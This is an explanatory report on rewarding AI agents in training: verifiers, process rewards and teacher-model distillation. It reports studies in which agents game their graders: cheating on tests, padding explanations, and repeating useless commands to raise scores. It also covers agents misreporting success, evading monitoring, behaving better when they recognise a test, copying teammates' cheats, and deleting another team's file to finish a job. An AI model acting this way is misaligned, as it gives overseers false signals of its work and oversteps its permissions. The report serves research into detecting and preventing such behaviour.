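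The comparison with the model's earlier version is good evidence that this training caused the change. But a training mix of 80 hackable environments is far more hackable than an ordinary one, and another language model simulated all the systems the agent attacked. The experiment shows what heavy exposure to hackable tasks can do, but doesn't estimate the effect when a small share of the tasks is hackable. Anthropic doesn't consider hacking the only cause of the summer's incidents.

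### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's account of the results.

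| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than exploiting a grader. It includes crossing a boundary to finish a job, such as freeing disk space by deleting a file that another team is using.

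Other tests give quite different rates for the same models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one environment designed to tempt the model, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

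This quick experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it suggests that a low score may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it forms beliefs about its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. During training, several leading models have reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward, without being prompted to.

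How often agents cheat also depends on the task. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking exercises. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Severe cases seem to be much rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce, found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of sessions and severe evasion of monitoring in a similar share.

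Agents can also learn to cheat from one another without any weight update. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

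Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on new problems. On a new task with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. A developer who lets agents share notes during training would therefore have to remove hacked attempts from the notes as well as withhold their rewards.

### Do verifiers have to change with the agent?

*The Verification Horizon* argues that a good verifier must be cheap enough to use at scale, faithful to what people want, and robust against agents that try to exploit it. It says most existing verifiers have only two of these qualities. Tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover little of what the user wants. Language model judges are cheap and faithful but easy to exploit, and human experts are faithful and robust but too expensive.

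The evidence supports the claim that all three qualities are hard to combine, but the division is too neat. Zeng and colleagues' attackers defeated the tests for more than half the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, so tests aren't reliably robust. The Qwen Team's judges agreed with people on fewer than half of individual comparisons between web pages, so they weren't very faithful either. A proof checker comes closest to having all three qualities, but only once someone has written the right specification, which takes careful human work.

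The Qwen Team also claims that no fixed reward can stay effective as the policy improves, so developers must keep rebuilding the verifier. It describes reward hacking as an inevitable result of continued training on an imperfect objective. It cites Rice's theorem, according to which no algorithm can decide a non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. The theorem is weak support for the claim, because a verifier doesn't have to handle every possible program. In Vero, for example, agents proved that particular programs met their specifications.

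Rajan's audit is better evidence for the claim, because a newer attacker more than doubled the share of hackable tasks while the tests stayed the same. Anthropic's experience also fits, although part of its problem was producing environments faster than it could review them. The monitor experiment doesn't test the claim directly, because the Qwen Team reports no run with a fixed list of patterns.

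Other results suggest that reward hacking isn't inevitable. When Zhang trained small models on leaky Python tests, false positives stayed a constant share of the rewards, and EleutherAI's models hardly learned to hack. A fixed verifier can be good enough if the policy can't find a flaw that it can exploit across many tasks. The verifier also doesn't have to be built by a model as strong as the agent, since repairs by the weaker GPT-5.6-Luna stopped most of the attacks that Claude Opus 5 made without hints.

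More capable models don't always cheat more. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI reports. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes ranging from the original training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. That fits the advice to keep improving verifiers, but it doesn't show how much they contributed.

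Together, these findings are a good reason to attack a verifier again whenever a clearly stronger model starts training on it, but they don't show that every fixed verifier will eventually fail.

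## How can individual steps be rewarded, and does it help?

An outcome reward records whether an attempt succeeded, but not which steps determined the result. Credit assignment would be much easier if developers knew the policy's chance of success at every point in the attempt.

Suppose a failed attempt at the invoicing bug has four steps. A researcher runs the policy eight times from the start and eight more times from the point reached after each of the first three steps, then counts how many of these continuations pass the tests:

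| Point in the attempt | Continuations that pass | Chance of success | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | |
| After step 1, listing the project's files | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | +0.125 |
| After step 2, finding the faulty loop | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.375 |
| After step 3, rewriting the whole module | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| After step 4, stopping | Attempt failed | 0 | −0.125 |

The largest drop comes at step 3, where the agent had already found the bug but broke working code. Outcome-only GRPO can't distinguish this step from the others because it gives every token of the attempt the same negative advantage.

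The changes add up to −0.25, the final value minus the starting value, because every value in between is added once and subtracted once. A successful attempt at the same task would total 1 − 0.25, or +0.75, whatever steps it took. The changes therefore divide the credit among the steps without changing how whole attempts rank.

### Bonuses that don't change the goal

Adding extra rewards to speed up learning is known as reward shaping. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of it that leaves the best policy unchanged. The developer assigns each state a number, called its potential, and gives each step the bonus

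bonus = γ × potential after the step − potential before the step

Here γ is a constant that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. If γ is 1 and every final state has a potential of zero, the bonuses in any attempt add up to the negative of the starting potential. All attempts at a task start from the same state, so they get the same total bonus and still rank by their outcome reward. The chance of success is a natural choice of potential. A crude guess is also safe, because a poor potential can slow learning but doesn't change which policy is best.

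Other bonuses don't offer this protection. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.2 each time it runs the project's tests and 1 for fixing the bug. An attempt that fixes the bug and runs the tests once earns 1.2, while one that runs the tests seven times and fixes nothing earns 1.4. A potential of 0.2 for having run the tests would avoid this, because running them again wouldn't raise the potential.

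Potential-based bonuses have no effect if GRPO adds them to a single total for each attempt. They then add the same constant to every attempt in the group, and GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group's mean reward. The bonuses can help only if the algorithm credits each step separately.

Rewarding each step with the chance of success itself, instead of the change in that chance, is also risky. In the example above, the failed attempt would collect 0.375 + 0.75 + 0.125 + 0 = 1.25, more than an attempt that fixed the bug in one step and earned 1. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that rewards of this kind can lead to a worse policy. They also prove that the advantage of a step, the expected result after taking it minus the expected result beforehand, is a safe reward. The estimates can come from any policy, not just the one in training. A new policy's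 expected reward equals that of the policy used for the estimates plus the expected sum of the advantages the new policy collects, so maximizing that sum also maximizes the expected reward. The proof requires accurate estimates, though, and the possible loss grows with their error.

### Labels from people

Researchers first collected step-level feedback for language models in mathematics, where people can check a solution line by line. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared it with outcome feedback on word problems. In the best-known study, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps of model-written solutions and trained a process reward model (PRM) on the labels.

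To compare the two kinds of supervision fairly, they trained smaller reward models on the same solutions, using a large PRM instead of humans to label them. Each reward model then picked the best of 500 solutions to a problem. Those trained on step labels did better at every amount of training data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Part of the advantage came from avoiding false positives, because checking only the final answer rewards solutions that reach it by faulty reasoning. When the large PRM judged whole solutions instead, the gap was smaller but remained. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain from process supervision in this study at about 8%.

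The comparison is about choosing among finished answers, so it doesn't show that a policy learns more from step rewards, although people often cite it for that. Human labels are also expensive, and Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of those in PRM800K, the collection from Lightman and colleagues' project, are wrong. An agent's trajectory would be harder to label than a page of mathematics, because the labeller would have to understand the code and the output of every command.

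### Continuing from each step

The method behind the table above needs no human labels. Math-Shepherd (2024) labels each step of a mathematical solution by having a model finish the solution several times from that step. It then trains a PRM to predict the results, so that new steps can be scored without more continuations. VinePPO skips the PRM and computes advantages directly from the average result of the continuations.

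This takes a lot of compute. Suppose an attempt has 30 steps, and eight continuations are run from each of the 29 points between steps. If every continuation also ended at step 30, together they would take 3,480 steps, 116 times as many as the original attempt. A coding agent would also need a copy of its sandbox at every point.

Even so, the estimates are noisy. If the true chance of success is 0.5, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of about 0.18. In the example, the drop of 0.625 at step 3 is more than three times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real. The rise of 0.125 at step 1 is about half the standard error and could easily be due to chance.

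A step can also be promising without being correct. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a policy may reach the right answer after a wrong step, for instance by noticing the mistake. They compare models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or confirm that there is none. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on continuation-based labels in the style of Math-Shepherd scored 28.9 out of 100, while the same base model trained on human labels scored 56.5.

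This is a serious flaw if developers want to know where the reasoning went wrong. It matters less for training, which aims to raise the chance of success, so a harmless mistake should be penalized only lightly. Continuations measure that chance directly, but only for the policy that produced them, so a good step can look worthless if the current policy is too weak to make use of it.

### Process reward models for agents

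Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, adapts the idea to agents without restarting them from each step. The method, AgentPRM, repeats three stages:

1. The policy makes thousands of attempts, several for each task. The software groups all attempts that took the same action after the same history and averages their later rewards.
2. A PRM learns to predict these averages from the history and the action.
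3. The policy trains to produce actions that the PRM scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous policy.

The third stage uses an online version of DPO, in which the PRM ranks two actions proposed at the same point. The PRM can safely rank them by their chance of success, because both share the same starting value and subtracting it wouldn't change the order.

Choudhury tested AgentPRM in the household simulation ALFWorld with a three-billion-parameter model, collecting 10,000 attempts per round. After initial fine-tuning, the model completed 64.9% of the unseen tasks. Three successive rounds raised this to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1%. The final agent reached 91.0% when it also proposed 16 actions at each turn and used a PRM to choose one. Prompted with the same instructions, GPT-4o completed 65.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76.1%.

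These results show that a small agent can learn from a PRM, but they include no comparison with the same agent trained on outcome rewards. The averaging also suits ALFWorld better than software work. Two attempts at the same household task often begin with the same few commands, but two attempts at fixing the same bug soon differ in wording or in the files they open. Most averages would then come from a single attempt, so the PRM would have to learn by combining evidence from many similar histories.

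Choudhury also trained a PRM on demonstrations instead of outcomes. This variant, InversePRM, learns to distinguish an expert's steps from the policy's own. It came close to the expert's performance after one round and needed fewer attempts than AgentPRM.

A general language model can estimate progress without special training. Kwok and colleagues used one to score a simulated robot's progress throughout each attempt. The robot's policy reached the same success rates in about 1.8 times fewer steps than with outcome rewards alone, and its final success rate was 76% instead of 69%. The same scoring method gave only a small benefit in mathematics, perhaps partly because the model scored whole responses there, so the reward still didn't separate good steps from bad ones.

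Kwok and colleagues added the level of progress to the reward at each step, rather than the change in progress, so the guarantee of potential-based shaping doesn't apply. Their scores may also partly measure how long an agent has been working. On command-line tasks, the rank correlation between the score and the step number was 0.85 in successful attempts and 0.77 in failed ones. Some failed attempts make real progress before they go wrong, but a developer who used these scores as step rewards would also reward a lot of activity that made no progress.

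### Step scores learned from outcome labels

A model can learn to score steps even when its training data contain only the results of whole attempts. PRIME, a method from 2025, trains a second language model to separate successful attempts from failed ones. This model's score for an attempt is a sum with one term per token. Each term compares the token's probability under the model with its probability under a reference copy, much as in DPO. The terms can be used as rewards for individual tokens or steps.

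This makes step rewards easy to obtain, but they may go to the wrong steps. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, a model from the PRIME project trained only on outcome labels scored 34.5 on ProcessBench. Adding labels from a stronger model raised the score to 46.6.

Fan and colleagues' own method, TIPS, gets far better results from the same kind of label. The model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as right or wrong, and then labels the whole solution. GRPO rewards the model only for labeling the whole solution correctly. A model that checks the steps carefully is more likely to do that, so training also improves its step checking.

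The researchers derive a minimum for how much the written reasoning must reveal about which steps are right:

information about the steps ≥ initial uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty due to wrong outcome labels − uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the steps were known

In mathematics, the last term is small because a solution with only correct steps nearly always has a correct answer. With 3,200 labelled solutions, TIPS raised the ProcessBench score of a four-billion-parameter reasoning model from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7 Opus, prompted without special training, scored about 79.

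With agents, the outcome more often fails to show whether individual steps were correct, since an agent can recover from a wrong command or fail because of something outside its control. On a benchmark of agent trajectories, TIPS raised the same model's accuracy at finding the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%, so the model still missed about half of the errors. Both benchmarks measure how well a model finds mistakes, but not how much a policy would gain from using that model's labels as rewards.

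### Exact checks of single steps

In some tasks, software can work out the best next step. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three games. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, a search program finds every move that begins a shortest solution. In Sudoku, a solver gives priority to cells whose value the rules already determine. In Minesweeper, a program uses what the player can see to calculate which hidden cells are safe, or least risky.

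The policy proposes four responses at each position. A move gets 1 if the solver would choose it, 0 if it is legal but not among the solver's choices, and −1 if it is illegal. In Sudoku, a wrong number also gets −1. The algorithm compares the four rewards, so every comparison is between moves from the same position. It then plays one of the highest-scoring moves and repeats this at the next position. Because each move gets credit only for its own score, the policy can't increase its reward by prolonging the game.

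The researchers trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B separately on each game and measured how often it won without the solver's help:

| Training | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| VinePPO, three continuations per position | 6.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| GRPO with outcome rewards | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
| Verifiable Process Rewards | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |
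| The solver itself | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |

The gains are far larger than the variation between test runs, but they reflect more than better credit assignment, because the solver also steered each game towards good positions, which GRPO had to find by chance. Each method generated 256 responses to the first move in every update, but Yuan and colleagues didn't match the total compute. They also trained only one model per method and game, and didn't test whether simply imitating the solver would have worked as well.

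The rewards have to be reliable. Randomly swapping the labels of 20% of the legal moves lowered the Sokoban score to 14.6%, barely above GRPO's. With 40% swapped, the score was 16.8%, a difference within the test's noise.

This approach doesn't carry over directly to software work, because a program that could name the best next command for an unsolved bug would itself be a powerful coding agent. Yuan and colleagues tried a substitute on customer-service tasks, where a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, suggested actions and the policy earned a reward for matching them. The policy succeeded 46.4% of the time on unseen airline tasks and 55.3% on retail tasks, compared with 34.8% and 43.4% for outcome rewards. There were only 23 airline and 53 retail tasks. In telecoms, which wasn't part of the training, the policy improved only slightly, from 20.2% to 22.5%. The reward here comes more from a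 teacher's preferences than from an exact check. A teacher can also score every token.

### Checks on an agent's work in progress

The work of software agents allows fewer exact checks, but some of its properties can be tested along the way. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) check individual items such as an equation, a quotation from a source or a version of a program that the agent has tested. Fixed rules score each item, and the points go to the step that produced it. Training uses only outcome rewards for the first 50 updates, then mixes outcome and step rewards in random proportions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, a four-billion-parameter model scored 60.2% with this method and 57.7% with ordinary GRPO.

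A passed check shows only that the item has the tested property. A quotation can be accurate but irrelevant, and a correct sum can use the wrong numbers. Making these checks a small part of the reward also doesn't reliably limit their influence. If every attempt in a group has the same outcome, the step scores alone determine the advantages, however small those scores are, as with the partial rewards for code that compiles.

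*Lean4AgenticRL* goes further in rewarding progress on software tasks. Its agent first explores the repository and writes a plan with stages, such as finding the cause of a bug, fixing it and verifying the fix. A language model turns the plan into a formal list of conditions and assigns each of the agent's later steps to a stage. The system then checks whether each stage met its conditions, using code where possible and a language model for the rest, so only part of the reward is exact even though the conditions are written formally.

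A successful attempt starts with a reward of 1 and a failed one with −1. Completing a stage adds 0.5 in a successful attempt and 0.2 in a failed one, and not completing it subtracts the same amount. The best stage of a failed attempt therefore gets −0.8, which is below the 0.5 for the worst stage of a successful one. Single commands can only reduce the reward, for instance by repeating an earlier command or doing nothing. The algorithm compares each step only with steps from the same stage of other attempts.

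The step rewards apply only when none of a group's attempts pass or at least 75% do. Outcomes in these groups provide little or no signal for comparing attempts. For other groups, which already have a useful mix of successes and failures, the system relies on the outcome reward.

### Deciding what counts as a step

A move in Sudoku is an obvious unit to reward, but an agent's work can be divided into tokens, commands or stages. A token is usually too small to judge on its own. A command is easier to judge, but opening a file may be useful only because of an edit ten commands later. A stage is closer to how a programmer thinks, but someone or something has to decide where it begins and ends. *Lean4AgenticRL* uses a language model to decide, and gives it only the current command and its neighbours. If the model puts a command in the wrong stage, the algorithm compares that command with others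 that served a different purpose.

The choice also affects which comparisons are possible. Yuan and colleagues could compare four moves from an identical position because a game has a simple state. Two coding agents that are both "repairing the cause" may have changed different files, and one may have much easier work left. A command can then get a low score because of the agent's earlier choices rather than the command itself. Smaller steps allow more precise credit but give the scoring model less information about each step.

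### Policies that exploit step rewards

The exploitation that led DeepSeek to avoid learned reward models also appeared in Choudhury's much smaller experiments. In one run with a fixed PRM, the agent's success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70%, while the PRM's scores kept rising. The agent had begun making attempts unlike those the PRM was trained on. Using an ensemble of PRMs did not reveal the problem, because all their scores rose together. Retraining the PRM on new attempts before each round helped, but a developer still had to measure the actual success rate to know when to stop training.

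Gupta and Joshi cite two more cases. In the first, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a PRM provided the reward for whole answers. Using the PRM only for groups in which every attempt failed avoided the exploitation. In the second, 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared when the researchers rephrased the policy's answers, so the policy had learned to write in a style the PRM scored highly as well as to reason better.

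Rules that penalize individual commands can prevent some of this. A 30-update experiment with *Lean4AgenticRL* removed the penalties for useless commands but kept the stage rewards. The policy learned to raise the judge's scores with useless actions, such as printing messages or rereading the same file. It used the kinds of commands the penalties target 66.8% more often than the untrained model did, and it scored only 49.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.0% with the penalties.

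Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured such exploitation on a task where software can calculate the true score. A four-billion-parameter model has to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked an action by naming which of ten features, such as the user's role or the tool involved, settled the decision. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program can find every smallest set of features that is enough to settle a decision. The true score falls if the model leaves out a deciding feature or names irrelevant ones.

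The model started with a true score of 0.731. The researchers then trained it for 150 updates with different verifiers:

| What the verifier rewards | True score after training |
|---|---|
| The true score (two runs) | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| The features a language model judge finds in the explanation | 0.865 |
| Features that are enough to settle the decision (two runs) | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Including the deciding features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.692 |
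| Stating the correct decision | 0.714 |

The model exploited both lenient verifiers by padding its explanations with unnecessary features. Naming all ten features is always enough to settle the decision, so a verifier that checks only whether the named features are sufficient doesn't penalize extra ones. In one late explanation, the model named eight features when three were enough. In the first run, the trained model scored 0.940 with this verifier, but its true score was 0.667. Rubrics that mostly reward answers for including things have a similar weakness.

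The outcome reward failed differently, giving no learning signal in 137 of the 150 updates because the model nearly always stated the correct decision from the start. Only process feedback could improve the explanations, but a lenient version of it was worse than no process feedback.

The language model judge did no measurable harm, although that result comes from one run. In an audit, it chose the worse of two explanations only 9% of the time. A language model can therefore be a safer source of step rewards than a fixed rule with an obvious loophole.

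Arunkumar and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction when they repeated the experiment in another software framework with different models and settings. Rewarding sufficient features lowered the true score relative to exact rewards in all ten runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. In three runs, the difference was within two standard errors of zero. The task also concerns the reasons for a decision, not a sequence of actions, but a coding agent that earned points for opening relevant files and lost none for opening irrelevant ones would have the same incentive to pad.

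### Is it harder to learn from outcomes alone?

Jia and colleagues show that an algorithm that sees only one reward at the end of each attempt doesn't always need more attempts than one that sees a reward for each step. They consider a fixed collection of attempts in which each step has a true reward, but the data record only the total. Their method finds step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, then trains a policy as if the data had included those rewards.

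A pile of shopping receipts works in a similar way. Even if each receipt shows only the items and the total, someone with enough receipts can work out the prices, provided the items appear in different combinations. For attempts with H steps, the error in estimating a policy's total reward is at most proportional to

H^1.5 × √(C ÷ N)

leaving out a logarithmic term. N is the number of attempts, and C measures coverage, or how much more often the policy takes any particular action in any particular state than the collected attempts did. Methods that see every step's reward also depend on C. Outcome data are therefore no harder to learn from, apart from a factor that grows as a power of H.

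C concerns single steps rather than whole attempts. Suppose the actions in the collected attempts were chosen at random from two options at each of 20 steps, and a new policy always takes the first option. The new policy takes that option twice as often as it appears in the data, so C is 2. Its full sequence of 20 actions would appear in only about one in a million collected attempts, so the ratio for whole attempts, which earlier analyses used, is about a million.

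This advantage depends on different attempts passing through the same states. A language model's state usually includes everything in its context, so two attempts that differ in one early word share no states after it. In discussing DPO, Jia and colleagues note that single-step coverage then becomes essentially the same as coverage of whole attempts. The theorem still holds, but for an agent with a long context, C can be so large that the theorem guarantees very little. In practice, a model treats similar contexts alike, which may recover some of the benefit, but the theorem doesn't measure how much.

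A policy that learns from new attempts also has to discover what to try. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes in a broad class of problems. It also describes a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed with outcome feedback grows exponentially with d, the number of features in the reward function. With a reward after each step, known methods need a number of attempts roughly proportional to d².

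Even in theory, then, step rewards can be essential in some problems and nearly redundant in others. The theory also assumes that the step rewards are correct, but a PRM trained on outcomes isn't given correct step rewards to learn from. It can combine information from many outcomes to score similar steps, and it can use what its base model has already learned, but it can't supply the missing rewards that make Chen and colleagues' problem easy.

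### When step rewards have helped

The clearest gains come from checks that add knowledge the outcome reward lacks. In the three games, the solver's advice raised success far above GRPO's, while VinePPO, which uses only the results of continuations, did worse than GRPO. VinePPO probably got little information from them, because a policy that almost never wins also loses most of its continuations. In customer service, an expert model's suggestions also helped by adding knowledge, although they helped less in an unfamiliar field.

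Step rewards also help when outcomes don't vary. *Lean4AgenticRL* gives the example of a programming task that its 27-billion-parameter model failed before training and at two later checkpoints, then solved at the end. Across the three failures, the share of stages the agent completed rose from two of eight to four of seven and then five of six. It reached five of five when the agent succeeded. This is a single, chosen example, but it shows the kind of progress an outcome reward misses.

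The evidence is thinner for software agents in general. In the 30-update comparison, *Lean4AgenticRL* passed the best outcome-only checkpoint within 10 updates, but that outcome-only run later collapsed. Pu and colleagues got large gains from outcome rewards alone. In Li and colleagues' experiment on repairing builds, step scores added about five points on top of a reward that already checked the final repair. The full *Lean4AgenticRL* recipe raised a nine-billion-parameter model from 44.0% to 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified and a much stronger 27-billion-parameter model from 83.0% to 84.2%. Those figures compare each model before and after training with the full recipe, so they don't isolate the effect of step rewards. The stronger model also had little room to improve on SWE-bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it had more room, it rose from 69.6% to 77.3%.

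The successful methods for software agents also keep step rewards secondary to the final result. *Lean4AgenticRL* sets its stage rewards low enough that a failed attempt can't score higher than a successful one, and Li and colleagues score steps in addition to checking the repair. Step rewards help less when an agent already produces a good mix of successes and failures, and they require another verifier that the policy may learn to exploit.

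## How does a teacher model supervise every token?

Step rewards come from a solver, a set of rules or a process reward model. A stronger language model can give more detailed feedback by scoring every token. This model is the teacher, and the model being trained is the student.

A teacher can help in three ways. In Agent-RLVR, the teacher wrote hints after failures, which changed what the student tried next. A teacher can also act as a judge, giving one verdict on the finished result of each attempt. In on-policy distillation, the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens. "On-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts, and "distillation" means transferring one model's abilities to another. DeepSeek used this method in the final training stage of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

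### From probabilities to advantages

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes the method in four steps:

1. The student attempts a task, and the software records the probability the student gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher processes the same text and computes its own probability for each of those tokens. It writes nothing itself, so one pass over the text is enough.
3. The software computes an advantage for each token: log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability).
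4. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the student is working on the invoicing bug and is about to name the next file to open. For simplicity, treat each file name as one token.

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paging module, which has the bug | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.69 |
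| The spreadsheet template | 0.4 | 0.02 | −3.0 |
| Any other file | 0.3 | 0.38 | +0.24 |

The token for opening the paging module gets +0.69, and the token for opening the template gets −3.0. If an attempt opens both files, each token gets its own score, whereas GRPO would give both the same advantage. The method doesn't compare attempts within a group, so it provides a learning signal even when every attempt fails. It can also use unfinished attempts.

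The quantity that this training reduces is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

reverse KL = sum over all possible tokens of student's probability × log(student's probability ÷ teacher's probability)

In the example, this is 0.3 × (−0.69) + 0.4 × 3.0 + 0.3 × (−0.24), or about 0.92. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. It equals the average advantage with the sign reversed, so raising the average advantage brings the student closer to the teacher.

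In reverse KL, the student's probabilities set the weights. Forward KL swaps the two models, so the teacher's probabilities set them. The choice matters for tokens that the student rarely writes. If the teacher gives a useful command a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.001, the command has an advantage of +6.2, but the student writes it only about once in a thousand tries. Reverse KL therefore works best on behaviour that the student can already produce, and Thinking Machines Lab generally fine-tunes the student on relevant material first.

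Some versions compare the two models' probabilities for many possible tokens at each position, not just the token the student wrote. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes both forms. Comparing more tokens gives a fuller correction but takes more memory.

### Why not copy the teacher's attempts?

A simpler method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's successful attempts, as Pan and colleagues did with attempts by GPT-4o and Claude. But the student then trains only on situations the teacher reached. If the student opens the wrong file early, it may face a situation unlike any in its training data and make further mistakes. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this exposure bias and notes that it compounds over long trajectories. On-policy distillation instead corrects the student in the situations it reaches itself.

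On-policy distillation can also take less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites Qwen Team figures in which a model trained by imitation scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The comparison presumably leaves out the compute used to create the teacher.

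The advantage over imitation can be much smaller for agents. In *Progress-Aware On-Policy Distillation for Multimodal Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a 27-billion-parameter teacher to train a four-billion-parameter student to answer questions that required web searches and information from images, audio or video.

| | Imitation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered without any tool | 10.8% | 2.2% |
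| Accuracy of those answers | 33% | 50% |
| Average number of tool calls | 7.8 | 17.1 |
| Attempts with more than 40 calls | 1.9% | 15.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 39.6% | 40.8% |

The student trained by imitation often answered too soon. It had copied the teacher's habit of sometimes answering without searching, but the teacher was right 48% of the time when it did so. The student trained by on-policy distillation instead kept searching after it had stopped finding new information. In its longest attempts, only 17% of the web searches were distinct.

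### The same model as its own teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is the student itself with extra information in its context, such as a reference solution, an error report or an earlier successful attempt. For the invoicing bug, the student might give the spreadsheet template a probability of 0.4, while the same model with the reference fix in its context might give it only 0.02. The student never receives the fix, but the −3.0 advantage pushes it towards the choice it would have made with the fix.

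A student can also learn this way from a teacher that returns only text, without token probabilities. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), the student can query a stronger model for advice during some of its attempts. The software stores successful attempts that used the advice. The student then tries the same tasks without advice, and a copy of the student with one of the stored attempts in its context scores each token of the new attempt. The researchers combined these scores with ordinary task rewards.

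A four-billion-parameter student improved from 45.3% to 59.8% on a benchmark of coding, shopping and other tasks, without an adviser during the test. A method that used task rewards without an adviser reached 54.2%, and the best competing method for learning from a text-only teacher reached 51.2%. A student trained with the adviser but without the token scores got 62.4% with the adviser's help and 47.5% alone. The token scores therefore helped the student keep what it had learned from the advice.

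### Scoring without knowing how the attempt ends

A token's score doesn't depend on what comes later. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a puzzle about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice melts, but the student treated the puzzle as plain arithmetic. The teacher heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

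This can help to locate a mistake, but it causes trouble in long tasks. One more search is often reasonable, but thirty searches may use up all the agent's turns. Such an attempt would get an outcome reward of zero, even though a teacher may accept every search in it.

Zhao and Yu found this pattern in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, an October 2026 study at NVIDIA. They trained a four-billion-parameter student with a nine-billion-parameter teacher in three text environments: the household simulation ALFWorld, the online shop WebShop and the science laboratory ScienceWorld. They first took the points from the fifth turn onwards where the untrained student's reasoning differed most from the teacher's, and had the teacher finish each task eight times from there.

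The teacher succeeded more often than the student had from the same points, with success rates of 44.2% against 39.9% in ALFWorld, 10.2% against 6.1% in WebShop and 27.5% against 18.6% in ScienceWorld. So it could still act usefully in situations the student had created, but its lead was small and it failed more than half the time.

The teacher's scores were less useful than its actions. The researchers rescored the student's reasoning after adding one of the teacher's successful endings to the teacher's context. The teacher then assigned 8–13% less probability to the student's hedging words and 6–17% less to words about searching, but only 3.5–5% less to other words. Without the ending, the scores did little to penalize delay, and the student trained on them ran out of turns in about a third of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld tasks and more than half of WebShop tasks.

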